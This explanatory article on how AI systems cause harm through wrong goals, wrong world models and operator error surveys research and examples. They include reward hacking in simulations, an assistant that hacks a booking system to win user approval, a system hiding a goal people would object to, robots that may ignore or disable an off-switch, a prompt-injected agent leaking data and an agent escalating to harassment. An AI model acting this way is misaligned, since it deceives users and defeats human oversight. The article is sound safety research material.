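# Wrong goals, wrong models of the world and operator error as sources of harm from AI in high-stakes settings

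## Three ways an automated decision can go wrong

Hospitals, carmakers, airlines, armed forces and software companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to recommend or carry out decisions. Some of these decisions are dangerous to get wrong, such as what drug dose to give, when to brake, which target to choose or whether to run a command that wipes a database. When such a system contributes to harm, it is usually because the system pursued the wrong goal, it had a wrong model of the world, or the people running it made a mistake. Researchers and engineers disagree about which of these causes matters most, and some doubt that this is a good question.

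### The parts of a decision

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, gives a simple way to take a decision apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* starts from acts (what the decision-maker can do), states (facts outside the decision-maker's control) and outcomes (what an act leads to in a given state). Each outcome has a probability, which may depend on the act, and a utility, a number for how good the outcome is. The expected utility of an act A is the average of the utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

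EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

The sum runs over all outcomes o, and P_A(o) is the probability of o if the decision-maker chooses A. The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

In the encyclopedia's example, a walker who puts the chance of rain at 0.6 is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has a utility of 0, and staying dry with free hands has a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the expected utilities are 4 for taking the umbrella and 4.4 for leaving it, so the walker should leave it. The chance of rain and the ranking of the outcomes are the same in both versions. A designer can therefore rank every outcome correctly and still build a system that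 picks the wrong act, because the choice also depends on how much better one outcome is than another.

An automated system has the same parts under other names. Its objective supplies the utilities, often as rewards or penalties, and its world model supplies the probabilities. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a world model in two steps. The system condenses its past observations and actions into an estimate of the present state, then predicts what would follow from each action it might take. A decision rule compares the predictions and selects an action.

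Few modern systems keep these parts separate. One neural network may perform every function, and Wang and colleagues' own breakdown describes functions without claiming that each has its own module. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a trained system also need not maximise the criterion that its designers trained it on. The scheme describes behaviour, and its parts can be hard to identify in a system's internals.

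The machine's operators are the people who configure it, instruct it, supply it with data, supervise it or override it. In aviation and medicine, they are clearly different people from the designers. The distinction is less clear with software agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks using tools such as web browsers. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses "operator" for whoever builds and deploys the agent and controls its objectives, instructions and tools. Designing and operating are still different jobs, even when one person does both.

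### A reservoir before a storm

Suppose a controller at a dam must decide whether to release water before a possible storm. Releasing the water loses 10, the value of the water. Holding it loses nothing if the weather stays dry, but loses 1,000 if the storm comes and the full reservoir floods the valley. The probability of a storm is 0.05, so the expected loss from holding is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. Releasing has a certain loss of only 10, so the controller should release the water.

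Weather forecasters know this as the cost-loss problem. In general, a precaution is worth taking when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss (Palmer and Richardson, 2014, *Decisions, decisions…!*). For the reservoir, that threshold is 10/1,000 = 0.01, and the true probability is five times as high.

The dam could still wrongly hold its water in at least three ways. The objective may value flood damage at 100 instead of 1,000, so that the expected loss from holding appears to be only 5. The world model may give the storm a probability of 0.005 instead of 0.05, which produces the same figure. Or the objective and world model may both be right, and an operator may dismiss the controller's recommendation to release water.

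| Case | Flood damage in the objective | Storm probability in the world model | Computed cost of holding | Controller's choice | What the dam does | Excess expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 | Release | Releases | 0 |
| Wrong goal | 100 | 0.05 | 5 | Hold | Holds | 40 |
| Wrong world model | 1,000 | 0.005 | 5 | Hold | Holds | 40 |
| Operator error | 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 | Release | Holds | 40 |

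All three faults lead to the same act and the same excess expected loss of 40 (50 − 10). Someone who saw only the closed gates could not tell which fault was responsible, and two of the faults could also occur together.

The result would not always look like a failure, because nineteen times in twenty the storm stays away and holding the water saves 10. The cost shows up over many decisions. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, shows that always taking a precaution is cheaper on average than never taking it whenever the event's frequency exceeds the ratio of cost to loss. Over 100 occasions like this one, always releasing water would cost exactly 1,000, while always holding it would cost 5,000 on average, from about five floods. Even so, a dam that always held its water might go a long time without a flood.

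Some errors don't change the decision. If the world model put the probability of the storm at 0.02, it would be badly wrong, but the controller would still release water because the expected loss from holding would be 20, against 10 for releasing. It would hold only if the estimate fell below 0.01. Wang and colleagues call an error "decision-critical" only if it changes a decision that bears on safety, such as which action the system selects or which plans it treats as feasible. Similarly, Sienicki and Sienicki point out that multiplying every value in an objective by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of actions. A controller that assigned a loss of 100 to the flood and 1 to the release would therefore still choose correctly. The figure of 100 does damage only because the loss assigned to releasing stayed at 10.

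Fixing one part also does not fix another. Wang and colleagues note that a well-calibrated predictor does not correct a misspecified cost. Correctly forecasting a flood probability of 0.05 does not help a controller that wrongly sets the cost of the flood at 100.

### The three sources of harm

A **misspecified goal** is an objective, given to a system or learned by it, that differs from what its designers intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes two ways this can happen. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of tasks.) In specification gaming, the designers' specification is flawed, for example because someone entered the wrong figure for flood damage in the objective. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns an unintended goal that fits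 its training data but leads to unintended behaviour in new situations. A reservoir controller trained only on dry years might learn to keep the lake full, because in those years keeping it full scored as well as managing it properly.

Wrong goals often enter through a **proxy**, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers care about. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with invented but plausible cases. In one, a power company's software runs its generating stations for profit through a heat wave. The objective leaves out wear on the turbines, and after five weeks dozens of them fail and the grid goes down. In another, managers tell a chip factory's software to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line. The software overheats and destroys the machines upstream, so no chips reach the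 packaging line and it can't have an outage. This is an example of **reward hacking**, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose.

A **wrong world model** misrepresents the present state of the surroundings or the effects of actions. Wang and colleagues call the first an error of state and the second an error of dynamics. A stuck gauge that shows the lake half full produces an error of state. A model that underestimates how fast the lake rises after rain has an error of dynamics. In Arnold and Toner's story of a chemical plant, the control software's goal is fine, but a windstorm disrupts several sensors, the software keeps reading "safe", and chlorine gas escapes through vents that should have been shut.

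An **operator error** is an act or omission by an operator that departs from what the task required. The term assigns no blame, since a confusing screen or a double shift may fully explain the error. Arnold and Toner imagine ambulance dispatchers who watch routing software send patients from all over New York to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice the odd pattern but don't intervene, because the software's odd decisions have turned out well before. Psychologists call this **automation bias**, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence or to miss what the machine fails to flag. The operator at the dam makes the opposite error by rejecting correct advice.

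In addition to these three, Wang and colleagues list errors of execution, which would include a gate that jams after a correct command to open.

The errors an operator can make depend on the kind of system. A **decision support system** recommends or ranks and leaves the action to a person, who can wrongly accept or reject its advice. A **control system** acts directly on a physical or digital process, using feedback from it, and its operators err mainly by stepping in too late, needlessly or not at all. Arnold and Toner observe that some systems decide and act within microseconds, so stepping in may not be possible. The same reservoir software would be decision support if it sent a recommendation to the duty engineer, and a control system if it operated the gates itself.

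The last term, **high stakes**, describes a setting where one or a few wrong decisions can cause severe or irreversible harm. Retraining a dam's controller after a flood, for example, does not undo the damage. Paul Christiano's essay *Low stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". In such a situation, as with a film recommender, only average behaviour over a long period matters, and developers have time to gather data and retrain the system before anything irreversible happens. Shah and colleagues consider it rare for a small number of actions to cause severe harm when no adversary is involved, but they reserve the phrase "severe harm" for damage to humanity at large, whereas a single death is severe by the ordinary standards of medicine or dam safety.

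### Where the borders blur

The three definitions are easy to tell apart in the table because each error there occurs in one place and has no stated cause. They can overlap once causes are included. If the designer gave the flood a penalty of 100 because they falsely believed that nobody lives below the dam, the controller has the wrong goal, but the designer wanted the right thing and got a fact wrong. If the world model contains 0.005 because an operator typed one zero too many, the controller has a false model of the world because of an operator's error.

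In Arnold and Toner's scenario, the power company has a blackout of this mixed kind a year before the heat wave. An engineer at the regional grid operator accidentally puts simulated data showing a huge surplus of electricity into a live public feed. The company's software reads the feed and shuts down several large plants within seconds. Investigators could fairly attribute the blackout to human error or to the software's false model of the world.

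The three sources of harm are even harder to separate in software agents, because operators state the objective in ordinary language. *AgentRx* (2026), a scheme for diagnosing agents' failures from records of their runs, has one category for agents that misread a tool's output and another for those that misunderstand the user's intent and so pursue the wrong objective. In the second category, a false belief about what the user wants has become a wrong goal. Chocron and colleagues describe an agent that is told to reduce customer cancellations, discovers that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates to harassment. The operator's careless instruction was the agent's objective, so the operator error and the misspecified goal are the same event. In another of their examples, an outsider redirects a browsing agent's goal by planting an instruction on a web page, and the agent reads it and starts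 sending out private data.

Much of the confusion goes away if one asks separately which part contained the error when the system chose its action and how the error got there. Wang and colleagues do something similar for the machine's side when they record the "first corrupted object" in a failure and trace what it affected downstream. In the dam example, the error is in the objective, and it got there because a designer falsely believed the valley was empty. Both answers are correct, and each calls for a different repair.

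### Misalignment and mistakes

Shah and colleagues instead classify harms by what the AI system "knows". In **misalignment**, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. A **mistake** is a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm when the system did not know that the outputs would lead to consequences the developer did not intend. In their example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid has no information that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and burns it out.

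This definition of misalignment depends heavily on the word "know", which it uses very broadly. Harm counts as misalignment if it comes from an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. The system counts as knowing the factor if researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the system's internal activity, to detect it, even if the system cannot put it into words. An extrinsic reason lies in surroundings that the system had no information about. For example, an AI might tell a joke about death, normally a funny one, to a user who happens to be at a funeral.

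Shah and colleagues include flawed beliefs, as well as wrong goals, among the intrinsic reasons for misalignment. In one of their scenarios, a stock-trading system profits from fraud in training and is penalised only when caught. The system might come to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate, and they count that as misalignment.

In the reservoir example, the wrong flood price would be misalignment, because the fault is in the objective. The wrong storm probability could be a mistake or misalignment. Holding the water was a mistake if nobody passed the storm warning to the controller, but it was misalignment if training had rewarded low storm estimates, even though the error is still a belief about the weather. An operator overruling good advice is neither, because the system's output was correct. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their risk areas overlap and leave gaps. They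 defined the areas by their remedies, which are more capable systems, automatic checks on each action and staged deployment for mistakes, and better oversight during training and monitoring afterwards for misalignment.

### Four views of the main problem

People who study these failures tend to take one of four positions. Some think the objective is the main problem, because the most serious harm comes from systems that competently pursue the wrong goal. Others think the main problem is the system's model of the world, and that systems with acceptable goals do harm chiefly by misjudging their situation or the effects of their actions. A third group thinks the weak point is the operator, who sets up the system, monitors it and has the last chance to stop it. A fourth group thinks accidents come from the way machines, people and organisations interact, and that no single part is to blame. This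 last view owes much to Charles Perrow's work on "normal accidents" in complex, tightly coupled systems and to engineers who study the whole loop of commands and feedback.

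## The view that the objective is the main problem

In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in *Science* that before people start a machine they cannot easily interrupt, they should be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". One of his examples was a machine that learns to play war games. If its rules for victory differ from what people want for their country, the machine may find a strategy that wins on points but destroys the country. Wiener also expected people to correct the machine too late, because it works much faster than they do.

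The computer scientist Stuart Russell has since offered a reason for this. When an objective depends on only some of the things a system can influence, the best-scoring solution often pushes the others to extreme values, which may be disastrous if people care about any of them. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room. It knocks over a vase because its objective does not include the vase. The paper also covers accidents in which the objective is right but the system learned from poor data.

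People who see the objective as the main problem argue that a machine with the wrong goal does more harm the better it works. On this view, improving a system's sensors, forecasts and planning will not make it safe, and may make it more dangerous.

### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

The reservoir controller shows that this claim holds for some wrong goals and not for others. With a perfect forecast, the controller that assigned flood damage a loss of 100 instead of 1,000 would behave correctly, because before a storm it would compare a loss of 100 with a loss of 10 and release the water. But if the designer had left flood damage out of the objective, no forecast would make the controller release water. Better planning might lead it to fill the reservoir earlier and higher, which would make the flood worse.

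Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse omissions of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only J of the attributes (J < L), and the robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as it can.

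If this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so it would not have finished optimising.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The table follows the system from an invented starting point with high diversity and well-being.

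| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy works well. The true value rises from 16 to 20, so anyone judging the proxy by these early results would have good reason to trust it. After that, each gain in revenue and engagement comes with a larger loss elsewhere. In the last step, the proxy gains about 0.14 and the true value loses about 1.86.

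The loss here is modest because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases where an attribute missing from the proxy can fall much further. Under its conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any given level. The main condition is roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. This holds, for example, when each attribute brings diminishing returns for the resources it uses. The theorem does not apply if the missing attributes need none of the resources that the proxy uses, or if they cannot fall low enough to do much damage.

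It also assumes that nobody revises the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra value that a small amount of resources would add if devoted to it. At the start of the example, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.5, compared with about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers chose the right proxy for that moment. At the best point, all four sensitivities equal 0.1, and the designers should stop the system or change its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly revising the objective in this way can guarantee improvement, provided the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the robot might waste resources, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately.

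### Larger policies in simulated traffic

In an early experiment, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt looked for the same pattern in trained systems (*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, 2022). They built nine faulty rewards across four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained agents of different sizes on each faulty reward, then scored the agents on the reward they had designated as the true one.

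In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway where simulated humans drove the other cars. The true goal was to keep journeys short, and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to make room, but average journey time also rose because the stopped car never finished its journey. The change was sudden, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from smaller networks.

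The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, four of them with a sudden change like this one. The kind of fault seems to have mattered. The true reward fell in only one of the four cases where the reward used included the right considerations but gave them the wrong weights. It fell in four of the five where the reward used measured something different from the true goal or covered only part of the road. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern matches the contrast between giving the flood the wrong weight and leaving it out.

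Pan and colleagues also gave the COVID-19 agent more accurate information about the epidemic by increasing the rate of random testing. Its proxy score stayed about the same, but its true reward fell slightly. The proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated in most of the simulations, so a high correlation did not make a proxy safe to optimise.

Some of these results depend on what the researchers chose to call the true goal. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they assumed the patient wants the cheapest treatment, but a patient who cared mainly about health would have called it a success.

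### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. These are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial product at a large academic hospital. The software automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile. It referred patients above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

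The study covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. Unusually for outsiders, the researchers had the software's inputs, scores and objective, as well as the patients' later costs and health records.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of risk, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At every score, they also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia. Obermeyer and colleagues used earlier medical studies to calculate that the gap in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

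The software did not use race as an input. The bias came from its label (the outcome an algorithm learns to predict), which was the patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The software predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to several possible reasons for this gap, including barriers such as transport and work, and worse treatment and lower trust within the health system. Because of the gap, even a perfect forecast of spending would have underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

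To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the same data, changing only the outcome to predict. The table describes the patients each algorithm put in the top 3% for risk.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of group who were Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
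| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the group but made the forecast of spending less accurate. The study's best-known figure, a rise in that share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation in which the researchers kept replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. The simulation shows how large the gap was, and none of the new labels produced a rise that large.

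Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have produced 18.3%, and the gap between the two figures could easily be due to chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have produced 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the company replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study using a different statistical measure, also found that the difference between Black and White high-risk patients disappeared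 when chronic conditions replaced cost, though differences remained among lower-risk patients.

### What crash rate would a self-driving car's objective accept?

The objective of a control system is often a formula that researchers can check directly. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked objectives used in research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. They reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and looked closely at ten. For nine of those, they could calculate the total reward for a car that stays parked and for one that sets off and crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score.

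Knox and colleagues then worked out how often a car could crash before each function would rate driving below staying parked. Let p be the probability of completing a trip safely. The function is indifferent between parking and driving when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a trip. Suppose a function gives 0 for staying parked, 10 for a successful trip and −90 for a crash. The two sides are then equal at p = 0.9, or nine successful trips for each crash. If a full trip is 10 kilometres and a crash happens halfway, that is one crash every 95 kilometres. Under this function, any car with a better record than that should drive.

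None of the nine functions required a car to be safer than a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 in the United States. The strictest would have allowed a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for those drivers. The functions came from research papers, and one was for a racing video game, so the result does not describe cars on public roads.

Researchers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties low. A car that is just learning to drive crashes often, and under a heavy penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the driving improves. In the papers they reviewed, all eight teams that described how they chose their reward weights had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the trained car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues warn that weights tuned this way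 may suit one learning algorithm in one test setting and have unknown effects elsewhere.

They also found that at least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded particular habits as well as results, such as staying near the centre of the lane. Such rewards can discourage good driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

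These results show that specialists often get objectives wrong, even on something as basic as how heavily to penalize a crash. They are weaker evidence that competence makes matters worse. All of these functions would presumably still score a safe arrival above a crash, so a better driver would crash less under any of them. As in the flood example, the low penalty causes harm when the bad outcome is possible but not certain, such as when a car has to decide whether to set out in a snowstorm.

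### Goals learned from people

Developers increasingly have AI systems learn objectives from people instead of writing the objectives by hand. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a system's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and developers then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), a researcher at Google DeepMind, explains how this can still produce the wrong goal.

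To work out what people want from what they choose, a system needs some assumption about how the two are connected. A common one is that people usually choose the option they value more, and do so more reliably when the difference is large:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the values of the two options to the person. In one of Dragan's examples, a user asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and gives the user someone else's reservation. The user sees a confirmed booking and approves. Suppose 95 of 100 users prefer this result to an honest message that the restaurant is full. The formula then gives the hack an advantage of ln(95/5), or about 2.9. That would be a sensible estimate if the users had known about the hack. Since they didn't, collecting more ratings of the same kind would only make the system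 more confident in the wrong answer.

The assumption also fails when people act against their own interests. Someone who wants to overcome an addiction may still, in the moment, reward an assistant that encourages it. A system that treats every choice as roughly rational will infer that the person wants the addiction.

Accurate feedback can also mislead if it covers too few situations. A little persuasion may help a tutor or an assistant, so a reward model trained only on such cases may learn to score persuasion highly even when there is too much of it.

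Ten years ago, Dragan worried that a robot told to tidy a room would dismantle a house of cards because it didn't know that anyone cared about it. A modern language model does know this. Dragan now worries that training steers the system towards the learned reward, and that nobody has a dependable way to make the model's knowledge of human wishes its objective instead. Asking the model directly was also unreliable. In an example from the talk, a model rejected a proposal to give people fake happiness when it had to explain its answer, but accepted it when it had to answer only yes or no. Dragan adds that a system that knows people would object to its goal has a reason to hide what it is doing.

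### Systems that treat their objective as uncertain

If designers can't write down exactly what they want, a system could treat what they did write as evidence of it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues developed this idea in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), using the example of an engineer, Alice, and a robot, Rob. Alice expects Rob to meet only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. When Rob then encounters lava, it may drive into it if it takes the reward literally.

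Inverse reward design starts from the assumption that Alice chose her reward because it leads to good behaviour in the places she had in mind. In symbols, the probability that she writes the reward w̃ when she truly wants w* is

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × V)

where M̃ is the environment she was designing for, V is the true value of the behaviour that w̃ produces there, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Rob then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the reward she wrote to the rewards she might have wanted.

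Alice may not mind lava, or she may count crossing it as a loss of 100. Her training environment contained no lava, so both possibilities fit what she wrote equally well. If Rob began by thinking them equally likely, he still does. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and crosses lava, a detour takes 14 steps and avoids it, and each step counts as a loss of 1. The direct route's total loss is 10 if lava is harmless and 110 if it is not, while the detour's is 14 either way. A planner that minimises its worst possible loss takes the detour, even though nobody told it that lava is dangerous.

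In small simulated grids, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this method did much better than taking the reward literally. The method needs a description of the environment the designer had in mind and a list of rewards the designer might have wanted. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which extends the method, describes different ways for a planner to be cautious. The planner can maximise its worst-case reward at each step or over a whole route, or compare each state with a familiar reference point.

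More recent work applies similar ideas. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trains a system on a hand-written proxy. People then compare the system's behaviour with that of a trusted reference system, and the method corrects the proxy only where it wrongly gave a high reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes a system learn less from rewards that are likely to be wrong.

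Uncertainty about the goal could also give a machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot waits and the user always decides correctly, the user allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the user decides wrongly 10% of the time, waiting is worth 6.8, which is still better than acting at once. At an error rate of 40%, waiting is worth only 3.2, and the robot does better by ignoring the user.

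If the robot were instead certain that the action was good, acting would be worth 10. Waiting for a user who errs 10% of the time would be worth only 9, so the robot would have no reason to wait. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves more generally that, when people are not perfectly rational, a robot will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds that a robot may also have a reason to disable the switch when it and the person see different parts of the situation, because it may have information that the person lacks.

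*AssistanceZero* (2025) proposes training assistants on this principle instead of RLHF. The assistant and the user share one reward function, which the assistant has to learn by working with the user. The assistant's success depends on the user's real goal, not their ratings, so it gains nothing by deceiving the user. But the method needs a good model of how people respond, and earlier models often behaved very differently from real people.

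This brings back the problem Dragan describes. Dragan argues that a system should keep track of every reward that fits the evidence, so that it does not mistake a coincidence in its training data for something people want. Tracking them all does not help when the feedback is consistently biased, as it was with the hacked reservation. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the more basic criticism that uncertainty about which utility function a person has is different from uncertainty about whether they have one. It also points out that goals inferred from behaviour in today's world may stop applying once the system has changed that world.

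### Are these just ordinary design errors?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still call it ordinary engineering, in which someone notices a poor target and largely solves the problem by choosing a better one. The care-management case supports this reading, since changing the label removed 84% of the bias without any new statistical technique, and Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that label biases are fixable. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also concede in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known examples of reward hacking are harmless and that designers can usually fix them by changing the objective.

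The repair in the care-management case depended on favourable circumstances, though. The harm built up over thousands of decisions, and the hospital had health records that showed needs the scores did not reflect. With a dam or a missile-defence system, the first clear evidence of a bad objective may be a disaster. Even in the care-management case, standard checks had not revealed the problem, because the software predicted costs accurately for both groups. The new label is also a proxy. If it counts only diagnosed conditions, it will still understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor.

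Theory also suggests that designers can't expect to find a perfect label. According to *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy is immune to hacking only if the proxy or the true reward scores everything the same. So for any useful proxy, some behaviour would raise the score while making things worse. The result does not show how much worse, or whether a particular system would find that behaviour.

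Marklund and colleagues examine how bad the results could be when a system pursues a fixed objective defined by outcomes. They measure how much information the objective contains about the designer's wishes. That amount can't exceed the length of the message, such as a set of human ratings, that the designer uses to convey those wishes. They argue that a safe objective for a sufficiently capable system in a complex world would need an impractically long message.

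They illustrate the role of capability with a humanoid robot. An untrained robot that moves at random falls over and does little harm, but a superintelligent robot that pursues a random objective might rearrange the world to satisfy it. Their theorems also show that limiting a system's capability by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces useful results, so an imperfect goal does not always lead to catastrophe. Their argument does not cover objectives that reward the right actions, for example by rewarding imitation of people.

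The sceptic's case is therefore strongest where mistakes are small, visible and reversible, and weakest where a capable system can do something drastic before anyone revises its objective. Even there, Marklund and colleagues' argument depends on the system knowing exactly how its environment works and choosing the best possible plan for its objective, so that anything that goes wrong must come from the goal. That is a strong assumption, because real systems often misjudge the situation they are in.

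## The view that the model of the world is the main problem

Most systems in dangerous work have goals that few people would object to. A self-driving car should reach its destination without hitting anyone, and a hospital alarm should go off when a patient is becoming dangerously ill. People who see the world model as the main problem point out that a better objective would not help a car that has mistaken a pedestrian for another vehicle.

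On this view, progress should usually make systems safer, because a system with an acceptable goal does less harm as it learns more about the world. But its model of the world can be wrong without any outward sign, and small errors in it can grow into large ones.

### Four kinds of error

An error of state can come from old data as well as from a faulty sensor, like the stuck gauge at the dam. *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* (Santoro, 2026) traces the missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, to a targeting database that had been wrong about the site for at least ten years.

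An error of dynamics can occur even when the system's estimate of the present is exact. Suppose a landslide has half blocked the dam's spillway. The controller reads the lake level correctly, but it predicts that open gates will lower the lake twice as fast as they will, so it opens them too late.

Sometimes the model has no category for what is happening. If the controller's model contains only rain and melting snow as causes of rising water, the controller will attribute the flood from a broken dam upstream to one of them. More evidence won't correct this, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each explanation by how well that explanation fits the evidence, so an explanation with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

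The categories may also be right but the conditions different from those in the training data. A controller that has learned from twenty ordinary winters how rain raises the lake may be badly wrong in a storm twice as heavy as any in its data, because soaked ground sheds water that it would normally absorb. Santoro warns that such errors tend to be systematic and hard to anticipate. Systematic errors do not cancel out over many decisions.

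These errors often occur together, since a system that misreads the present will usually mispredict the future too. However, they need different fixes. For example, fresh data will correct a stale input but will not add a missing category.

### How small errors grow

A model that is nearly right at every step can be badly wrong about a long plan. The standard result on this in reinforcement learning is the simulation lemma. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh used it in 2002 to work out how accurate a system's model of its environment must be for the system to act almost optimally.

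In a common version, a system earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and a reward one step later counts only γ times as much. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the most the system can earn is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 100. Suppose that at each step the model puts at most a fraction ε of the probability in the wrong place. If the true chances of two outcomes are 0.7 and 0.3 and the model has 0.699 and 0.301, then ε is 0.001. For any fixed plan, the gap between the value the model predicts and the true value is then at most

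γε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, this comes to 9.9, about a tenth of the maximum. (Some textbooks sum the differences over all outcomes, which makes the same error 0.002, and halve the formula to match.) The term 1 − γ appears twice because a long plan gives the model many chances to go wrong, and each error can affect everything that follows. If γ rises to 0.999, the same ε allows a gap of 999 out of a maximum of 1,000, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing.

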